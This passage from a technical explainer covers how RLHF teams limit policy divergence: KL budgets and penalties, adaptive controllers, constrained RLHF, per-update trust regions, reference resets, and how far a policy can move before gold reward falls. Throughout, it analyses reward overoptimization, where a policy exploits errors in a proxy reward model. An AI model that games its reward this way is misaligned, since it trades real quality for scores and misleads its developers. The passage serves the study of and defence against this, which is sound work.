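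A data weight also has the least effect where a reward model's estimates are most certain. With κ = 5, halving the data weight η from 1 to 0.5 lowers the weight on a direction with little information (h = 1) from 0.17 to 0.09, but on a direction with h = 2,500 the weight falls only from 0.998 to 0.996. If annotators share a preference for long answers, length is probably one of the well-informed directions. If a longer but worse response wins 65% of 1,000 votes, halving the data weight increases the standard error from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points but leaves the estimate at 65%.

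## Controlling divergence with a budget or trust region

Empirical Bayes can shrink the reward, but it leaves λ for the team to choose. Some teams instead set a KL budget K, the maximum number of nats the policy may move from the reference, and the training code adjusts λ to match. Unlike λ, K does not depend on the units of the reward, but a sensible value still depends on how reliable the feedback is.

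### Why caps and penalties give the same policies

With a budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le K$$

If the policy that is optimal under a penalty of λ lies exactly K nats from the reference, no other policy within a budget of K nats can have a higher expected proxy reward. Such a policy would have more reward and no more divergence, so it would beat the optimal policy on the penalized objective, which is impossible. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the optimal policy's divergence rises smoothly from zero to a maximum, where the policy produces only the highest-scoring responses. Every budget below that maximum therefore has a matching λ.

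For two equally likely responses with scores one point apart, a budget of 0.37 nats allows a 90/10 split. A penalty of λ = 1/log 9, or about 0.46, produces the same split. A budget above 0.69 nats has no effect, because even a policy that always picks the better response diverges from the reference by only that much.

λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It equals the extra proxy reward per nat that a slightly larger budget would allow. In the example, raising the budget by 0.01 nats would add about 0.0046 points.

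In the normal model, where the divergence is v/(2λ²) and v is the variance of proxy scores within a prompt, a budget of K implies

$$\lambda = \frac{\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 2 nats gives λ = 0.5 and a budget of 8 nats gives λ = 0.25.

A budget usually limits the average divergence over prompts, so one λ applies to all of them and some use more of the budget than others. Suppose the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. An average budget of 5 nats gives λ = 0.5, and the policy diverges by 2 nats on each prompt in the first half and 8 nats on each prompt in the second. If the wider spread comes from noise in the proxy, most of the budget goes to the prompts where the proxy is least reliable.

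After training one policy, a team can approximate policies with different KL budgets without retraining. It can do this by rescaling output scores, as ε-DPO does in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the policy was trained with a KL coefficient of λ, multiplying the difference between its scores and the reference's by k approximates training with λ/k. The match is inexact because the rescaling adjusts each token separately, while the closed-form solution applies to whole responses.

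### Changing the reward model

Suppose a team trains at λ = 0.5 with a proxy whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy moves 2 nats from the reference policy. The team then fits a new reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 3. At the same λ, the policy would move 18 nats. With a budget of 2 nats, the team would instead raise λ to 1.5, and the policy would move as far as it did before.

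*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) partly addressed this problem by normalizing the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. But that variance includes differences between prompts, so two normalized reward models can still have different spreads within a prompt. Even with a normalized reward, runs with the same penalty and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, a problem that a budget also solves.

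A fixed budget adjusts only partly to noise. If the error variance rises from zero to the variance of quality, v doubles and the implied λ rises by 41%, whereas the rule λ = c/ρ would double it. In the normal model, the best budget is proportional to the proxy's reliability ρ, so a team that reuses its budget with a much less reliable reward model will let the policy move too far from the reference policy.

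Budgets also don't carry over between training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of n samples does for the same amount of optimization. A budget that suits best-of-n sampling would therefore stop reinforcement learning early.

### The adaptive controller

To reach a target divergence, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training. In the notation used here, their rule is

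$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. The coefficient λ then rises by 2%, for example from 0.1 to 0.102, instead of the 5% it would rise without clipping. λ stops changing only when the divergence equals the target, so if training converges, λ settles at the Lagrange multiplier for that budget.

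Clipping prevents one noisy measurement from changing λ much, but it makes large corrections slow. Doubling λ takes at least 35 updates. At the start of training, the divergence is far below the target, so the rule lowers λ by 2% per update. If this continues for 100 updates, λ falls to 13% of its initial value. The policy may then overshoot the target, and λ needs about 100 more updates to recover.

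*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes an experiment in which reward rose at first and then fell midway through training. The experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, with an adaptive KL coefficient that started at 0.05. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward.

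Ziegler and colleagues used the controller to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages of fiction in a given style. The KL targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, over continuations of 24 tokens. With 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. The KL limit guarded against errors in the reward, and because labelers judged only style, the researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

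A policy can reach the target divergence without achieving the best reward possible at that divergence. In a simulation with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After training on the usual two million continuations, their policies received significantly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL. Longer training mostly closed the gap.

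The controller also treats the budget as a target instead of an upper limit. If the proxy were pure noise, the best policy would be the reference itself, but the controller would still keep lowering λ until the policy had moved 6 nats. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum λ, but choosing that minimum raises the original problem of how to set λ.

Finally, the controller needs an accurate estimate of KL. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the common practice of clipping each response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), so that rare extreme values do not destabilize training. More samples reduce the noise in the estimate but do not remove the error from clipping. If the code clips log-ratios at 5 nats and the controller uses the clipped average, the estimate can never reach a target of 6, so λ keeps falling throughout training.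 The team should therefore give the controller an unclipped estimate.

### Constrained RLHF

A team can also turn the problem around and limit the reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look for the "proxy point", the proxy reward beyond which further increases make the gold reward fall. They then train the policy to stay as close as possible to the reference while reaching that reward. If θ is the required reward and μ its multiplier, the objective is

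$$\min_{\mu \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mu\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \theta\right)$$

For a fixed μ, this objective has the same optimal policy as the usual one with λ = 1/μ. A reward target therefore selects from the same set of policies as a KL budget or penalty.

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier μ in proportion to how far the reward falls short of its target. If the target is 2 points, the policy scores 1.5 and the step size is 0.1, μ rises by 0.05. When the reward exceeds the target, μ falls, but never below zero. With several reward models, each has its own target and multiplier, so the multipliers also replace fixed weights on the rewards.

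These updates can oscillate. The standard convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies visited during training, but teams deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to obtain a guarantee for the final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues instead kept the multipliers within a fixed range by passing them through a smooth S-shaped function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied their method to a single learned reward model but used clipping in place of the smooth function, reporting that the function kept multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its target.

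Moskovitz and colleagues tested the approach by training GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One proxy measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. Two versions of the method, one that required each proxy to reach at least its target and one that required it to match the target, ended with higher gold reward than PPO with fixed weights. A third version, which maximized the proxies under upper limits, was unstable and did less well.

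Setting the targets 10% too low produced faster early gains but a lower final score. When the targets were 10% too high, the policy kept optimizing the proxies past the point where they were useful. Because the two proxies were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the pair found by studying each proxy alone.

Finding the targets took ten training runs with repeated measurements of gold reward. The researchers also chose PPO's weights from ten runs, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Another version searched for the targets within a single run, using an algorithm that tries nearby values and moves towards the better ones. It performed well, but it settled on a local optimum in one run, and the range of workable targets was small enough that the starting values might already have been good.

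Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all these methods need some access to the true objective. In the experiment, a formula computed it automatically, but a team that trains on human opinion would need new ratings at each stage. Constrained training therefore helps a team that already knows where its proxy stops being useful, but it doesn't help a team find out how far to trust labels of unknown quality.

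### Limits on each update

Researchers also use "trust region" for a limit on how far the policy moves in a single update, measured from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, caps the KL divergence between successive policies. PPO replaces the cap with a rule that requires less computation and removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. If the old policy gave a useful token a probability of 0.30, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.36.

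These limits protect against a different failure, in which a very large update could ruin the model even with a perfect reward. Each update relies on responses from the old policy, so the estimate of which changes are improvements becomes unreliable if the new policy differs too much.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) refines the per-update limit by restoring an explicit KL cap for each token. If an update exceeds the cap, the method replaces the new distribution with the closest one within the cap. Storing full distributions over more than 100,000 possible tokens would take too much memory, so the method keeps only the most probable tokens. Five to ten tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability. On tasks with checkable answers, success rates were roughly 3–10 percentage points higher than with clipping in mathematics and 7–18 points higher in programming. Becker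 and colleagues say that the method does not hold the policy near a fixed reference.

*ETR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) varies the size of the clipping range, which starts at 0.2 and widens for responses that score well above the average for their prompt. It also widens by up to 0.1 for prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time, because the model can learn the most from those prompts. With Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.1% to 51.5%. This reasoning depends on a checker that is nearly always right. Errors in a learned reward can also make scores vary within a prompt, and a wider range would then let the policy learn those errors faster.

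#### How small steps add up

Even a strict limit on the divergence of each update places almost no limit on the policy's total divergence from its starting point. In the normal model, an update that moves the average score by d standard deviations has a divergence of d²/2. After n such updates in the same direction, the average has moved nd standard deviations and the total divergence is n²d²/2, which is n² times that of one update. With a cap of 0.01 nats per update, 30 updates can produce a total of 9 nats, and 100 updates can produce 100 nats. If the updates went in unrelated directions, 100 of them would produce only about 1 nat. The same-direction case is the relevant one because training on a proxy consistently pushes the policy towards higher scores, including scores raised by the proxy's errors.

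The same is true of clipping. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch goes from 1% to over 50% in 22 batches.

The total departure determines how far the policy has moved from the responses on which the proxy was accurate. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between expected proxy and gold reward by the reward model's typical error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away. The bound does not depend on any per-update limit. In the normal model with unchanged prompts, the factor is e^K, which is about 7 at 2 nats and about 400 at 6. This is a worst case, and actual errors may grow much more slowly.

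The original form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO, clips changes relative to the previous policy and adds a KL penalty relative to the reference. Many developers now drop the penalty for checkable rewards. Clipping alone does not limit how far the policy drifts from the reference over many updates.

### Moving the reference

In between these two kinds of limit are methods that measure divergence from a reference and update that reference during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, do this for DPO and call the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". A soft update, made at every training step, mixes the policy's parameters into the reference:

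$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

A hard update copies the whole policy into the reference once every set number of steps.

Updating the reference model is meant to counter a side effect of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses and so shifts probability to text unlike either. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this becomes hard to reverse as margins grow, because the loss flattens out. Updating the reference brings the margins back towards zero, where the loss still curves.

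Updating the reference also changes what β controls. With α = 0.6 and a policy that moves steadily, the reference trails the policy by about two-thirds of one step. Margins measured from the reference therefore stay small, and labels that ordinary DPO would already have fitted keep changing the policy. How far the policy moves in total then depends largely on the learning rate and the length of training.

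Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on HH dialogues and TL;DR summaries, using Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and GPT-4 as judge. TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in five of the six combinations of model and dataset with hard updates every 512 steps, and in three with soft updates at α = 0.6. The gains were larger for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates, although the DPO figure came from another group's run of the same setup. The gain was smaller when the starting model already followed instructions well, from 40.3% with DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates.

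Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained the smallest Pythia model with several values of β and plotted quality against KL from the original reference. The methods did equally well at low KL, but at high KL the quality of ordinary DPO declined and that of TR-DPO stayed higher. This suggests that lowering β in ordinary DPO would not have produced the same result. GPT-4 scored quality on 150 provocative prompts, so the evidence covers a narrow range of uses.

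#### Why resets resemble a smaller coefficient

The equivalence mentioned earlier, between k rounds of resets at λ and a single run at λ/k, has a simple derivation. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round, with coefficient λ, gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\lambda}$$

The second round starts from π₁ and uses it as the reference, so

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{\hat r/\lambda} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2\hat r/\lambda}$$

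Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so the exponent after k rounds is kr̂/λ. If rounds stop early, the match is only approximate.

Resets can therefore hide how far the policy has moved from the original model. With a proxy standard deviation of 1 and λ = 0.5, each round moves the policy 2 nats from its current reference. After five rounds the policy is 50 nats from the original model, because divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. A log of KL from the current reference would never exceed 2 nats. A team that uses resets should also log KL from the original model and apply its budget to that figure.

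In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets achieved higher gold reward in experiments on TL;DR summaries, where a large reward model provided the gold reward. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than human-written ones.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
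| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets greatly helped three of the four models under GRPO, while TR-DPO barely differed from DPO. According to the paper, long rounds let the policy settle where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The proxy is probably wrong at sharp, isolated peaks, so avoiding them keeps the policy where the proxy is more accurate. In the Pythia 1B run, the proxy's error on the policy's own responses did fall late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising. DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to avoid, which may be why resets helped it so little.

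The advantage of resets did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, resets beat a tuned KL penalty by half a point for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but lost by half a point at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 points at 3 billion. Penalizing steep gradients directly, with no KL term, did better than either method at all three sizes. The theory behind this gradient penalty does not rule out regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, and a preference for length that annotators share could easily produce one.

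### Setting the size of the region from the noise

None of these methods calculates the limit from the quality of the data. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) proposes TRUST, an algorithm that does so in a much simpler setting. A learner has a fixed list of options, called arms, with a few noisy reward samples for each, and must choose probabilities for the arms without collecting more data.

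The reference policy gives each arm a probability proportional to N_i/σ_i², where N_i is the number of samples and σ_i the standard deviation of their noise. If Δ_i is the change in an arm's probability, the trust region consists of all policies that satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{N_i} \le \varepsilon^2$$

where ε here is the radius of the region. The left side is the sampling variance of the estimated improvement over the reference. Suppose there are 10,000 arms with one sample each and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Moving 10% of the probability onto a single arm gives the estimated improvement a standard error of 0.05. Spreading the same 10% over 1,000 arms reduces it to about 0.002, because independent errors average out. A KL budget also favours spreading, but it makes no distinction between an arm with one sample and an arm with a hundred.

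A larger region contains better policies, but also more policies that look good only because of noise. To choose the radius, TRUST estimates how much improvement noise alone could appear to produce. For each candidate radius, it simulates many sets of pure noise, records the largest apparent gain of any policy in the region on each set, and takes a high percentile of those gains. It subtracts this percentile from the best estimated improvement on the real data and picks the radius with the largest difference.

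Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with 5,000 good arms, whose rewards lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and 5,000 bad arms, whose rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each arm is sampled once. About seven bad arms produce samples above 1.5, which no good arm can do, so choosing the highest sample always picks a bad arm, with an expected reward of 0. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each sample does not change the choice, because every arm has the same margin. Choosing an arm at random earns 0.5 on average. TRUST earned 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, with a guaranteed minimum of about 0.6. It chose a radius 1.2% as large as the largest possible radius.

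A second test used 1,000 arms whose average rewards rose gradually from 0 to 1. TRUST and the method that subtracts a margin earned nearly the same on average, 0.73 and 0.72, but their worst results in eight runs were 0.66 and 0.24.

The team with 20,000 comparisons can't apply TRUST to individual responses. The algorithm requires at least one sample for every arm, and a language model can write far more responses than anyone could rate. It also requires the noise level of each sample, which the team doesn't have. Preference labels compare responses instead of measuring their rewards, and a reward model that fills in the missing scores makes related errors on similar responses. If it overrates long answers, spreading probability over a thousand of them won't average out the error.

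In reinforcement learning problems with a few known policies, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of arms by treating each whole policy as an arm and the total reward from each attempt as a sample. A team could do the same with a dozen saved checkpoints, but it would need ratings of each checkpoint's own responses, which its existing comparisons do not provide.

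## How large a budget the overoptimization experiments support

To set a KL budget, a team needs to know roughly how far the policy can move before gold reward starts to fall. Most researchers study this in simulations, with a large reward model supplying the gold reward. The shape of the gold reward curve is fairly consistent across their experiments, but the experiments are much less informative about where it peaks, because the peak depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

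### The two fitted curves

In the best-known of these experiments, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no noise and the proxies' errors came only from limited data and size. They then optimized against each proxy with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples.

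Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each method and proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best budget, which is (a/2b)² nats for best-of-n and e^(2(a/b − 1)) nats for reinforcement learning. If a/b were 2, these would be 1 nat and 7.4 nats. If b then fell by a fifth, they would rise to 1.6 and 20 nats. The budget for reinforcement learning is thus very sensitive to b, and a team cannot estimate b without gold rewards.

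Whatever the values of a and b, a reinforcement learning run keeps 95% of the maximum gain at half the best budget and 92% at double. For best-of-n, the figures are 91% and 83%. A rough estimate of the best budget is therefore good enough, and it is safer to guess too low than too high.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

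The curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can change erratically. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, the sample with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top sample out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The top sample out of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

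### Reward models of different sizes

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same under reinforcement learning, so gold reward peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one improved less.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a similar effect when they trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, average benchmark performance dropped sharply as λ shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it dropped less and peaked at a lower λ. They chose λ = 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. If both models' scores had the same spread, the lower value would allow about 2.4 times the divergence. But they did not normalize the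 rewards, and they note that reward models can have very different output ranges, so part of the gap between the two coefficients may reflect the scale of the rewards.

Their results also show that the peak depends on which measure is treated as the gold reward. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest λ they plotted, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the proxy and the judge probably favored some of the same kinds of responses. In a longer run with the larger reward model, scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked halfway through the first epoch and mathematics scores peaked at the end of it, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept improving for all three epochs.

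### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

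With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a low β did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference policy. IPO reached a lower KL at the same β and overoptimized less. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and started to decline almost immediately. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding about small proxy reward models, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model.

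The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Because these two formulas diverge beyond the data, a team should be careful about using either to predict a peak that it has not reached. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a team can't rely on these training statistics instead.

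### How the budget grows with the number of labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b followed no simple formula.

Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_r. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The team has M comparisons, whose pairs it chose without knowing the rewards, and a reference policy that ignores reward. No policy with an average divergence of K nats or less can then improve on the reference by more than

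$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate arguments. For the budget, a standard inequality says that for any positive t, the policy's gain is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\left(K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(r-m)}\right]\right)$$

where m is the average reward. For normal rewards, this equals K/t + tσ_r²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ_r, where it equals σ_r√(2K).

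A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ_r√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Once K passes roughly log(pM), more divergence produces no further gain. For the team with 20,000 comparisons, that point is 9.9 nats if p = 1. Ten times as many labels would raise it to 12.2 nats and would raise the ceiling on the gain from 4.6 to 5.1 standard deviations. The matching λ in the normal model would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20 if proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1.

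No one knows p for a real dataset, and setting it to 1 is optimistic because it means every comparison helps with every prompt. At p = 0.01, the budget for 20,000 comparisons would be 5.3 nats, the same as for 200 comparisons at p = 1.

The formula also leaves out c, the harm per nat of divergence. With perfect knowledge of rewards, λ equals c, and the best budget in the normal model is σ_r²/(2c²). If σ_r is 1 and c is 0.5, this budget is 2 nats, and the limit set by the data is irrelevant. If c is 0.05, it is 200 nats, far above the limit set by the data. A team should therefore treat log(pM) as a cap on the budget that c implies.

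#### Can a policy reach the bound?

Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come close if the team chooses its comparisons well. The team takes about √(2M) responses, or 200 in this case, and compares every pair once to get a full ranking. The policy then picks the top-ranked response from a random subset of about e^K. For large datasets, the gain approaches σ_r√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). With 20,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term in the minimum is 5.3, so even with well-chosen pairs, the theory only places the largest useful budget between about 5 and 10 nats. Ordinary preference data, in which most responses appear in one comparison, should do worse.

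Label noise doesn't change the ceiling, but it multiplies the gain that the theorem guarantees by a constant that can be very small. The constant depends only on s/σ_r, the noise scale relative to the spread of gold reward. When s equals σ_r, the paper's bound on the loss from a noisy ranking falls below one standard deviation only with about 10³⁵ responses. The real loss is surely far smaller, since the bound is loose, but the theorem gives little assurance that noise is harmless in a dataset of ordinary size.

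#### The experiment with 300,000 labels

The experiments are better evidence on noise. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, adding prompts as the dataset grew. On 128 new prompts, each proxy picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of samples.

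For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the optimal policy for a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

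For the two smaller proxies, they repeated the experiment with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The √log M line still explained about 95–96% of the variance. However, Bradley–Terry noise mostly reverses labels on pairs of similar quality, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of mistakes on easy pairs or errors that annotators share.

The experiment strongly supports slow growth with M, but it doesn't test the recommendation to set K near log(pM), because it measured how high gold reward peaked, not the divergence at which it peaked. Choosing the best of 8,192 samples reaches a divergence of only 8 nats, below the 12.6 that the formula gives for 300,000 comparisons at p = 1. Each fitted line also had two free constants, so the fits do not confirm the factor σ_r√2. Gold scores on the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed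 towards low values, so there is probably less to gain at the top than the normal model assumes.

The theory also predicts a plateau instead of a decline. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so optimizing it can never lower expected gold reward. A response that nobody compared gets the average score. A neural reward model, however, has to extrapolate and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score.

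### Which errors make gold reward fall

A proxy can be quite inaccurate without causing any decline in gold reward. In the simplest case, described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the proxy adds the same constant to every score and so ranks responses perfectly. As noted earlier, independent normal errors do not make gold reward fall either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this result to any independent errors with light tails, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. With such errors, gold reward grows without bound as λ approaches zero if it has no upper limit.

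Gold reward can fall if the errors depend on quality, even when they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a proxy error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. If a policy keeps only responses that score above 1, their average gold reward is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 0.32, because nearly all the highest-scoring responses are then middling ones with large positive errors. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but at extreme thresholds the average rises again towards a limit of 1.) Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

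#### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors are worse, because a KL penalty barely restrains a policy from exploiting them. Suppose the error follows a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but produces many more extreme values. About one response in 900,000 then has an error above 100. If the policy produces such responses 1% of the time, expected proxy reward rises by about 1.5 points with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If 0.1% of its responses instead have errors above 1,000, it gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of 0.013 nats. With errors above 10,000, the divergence is 0.002 nats. Gold reward does not improve in any of these cases. If the error were normal with the same variance, a gain of 1.5 points would require at least 0.375 nats.

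If the proxy reward r̂ is truly heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of e^(r̂/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the penalized objective has no maximum. A fixed KL budget is not a reliable defense either, since Kwa and colleagues expect that at constant KL the policy's exploits would become more severe and its other responses would get worse. Capping the proxy's scores removes the problem, but a cap can distort the reward if real quality has rare extremes.

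Current reward models do not seem to have such heavy tails. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This evidence is good but incomplete, because they could not search every sequence.

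#### Poor coverage

A more likely cause of decline is that the data contain too few examples of the responses the policy moves towards. Suppose the team's 20,000 comparisons all concern one prompt and so contain 40,000 responses from the reference. One policy picks evenly from the best-scoring 2% of responses. Another gives half its probability to a single high-scoring response that the reference produces once in 10,000 samples, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Both policies are 3.9 nats from the reference, but the dataset contains about 800 examples of what the first policy writes and only about four of the response that the second policy writes half the time.

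Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this difference with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The coefficient C is 50 for the first policy and about 2,500 for the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error under a policy is at most √C times its root-mean-square error under the reference. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.7 for the first policy and 5 for the second. C equals the χ² divergence up to a constant, so penalizing χ² directly limits the average error. For rewards with a range of 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a KL penalty lets the probability of a response grow by a factor of up to about 22,000, while a χ² penalty limits the factor to about 11.

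Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. They prove that how much data χPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers a good policy, whereas DPO's requirement depends on the worst-covered policy it could represent. In one constructed example, every β makes DPO either overoptimize or stay too close to the reference. The practical advantage may be smaller, since χ² beat KL by less than the variation between runs in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier.

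A team that switches to χ² still has to choose a coefficient. The best value depends on gold reward and on the coverage of policies the team has not yet trained, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select that value from data.

### Do noisier labels need a larger coefficient?

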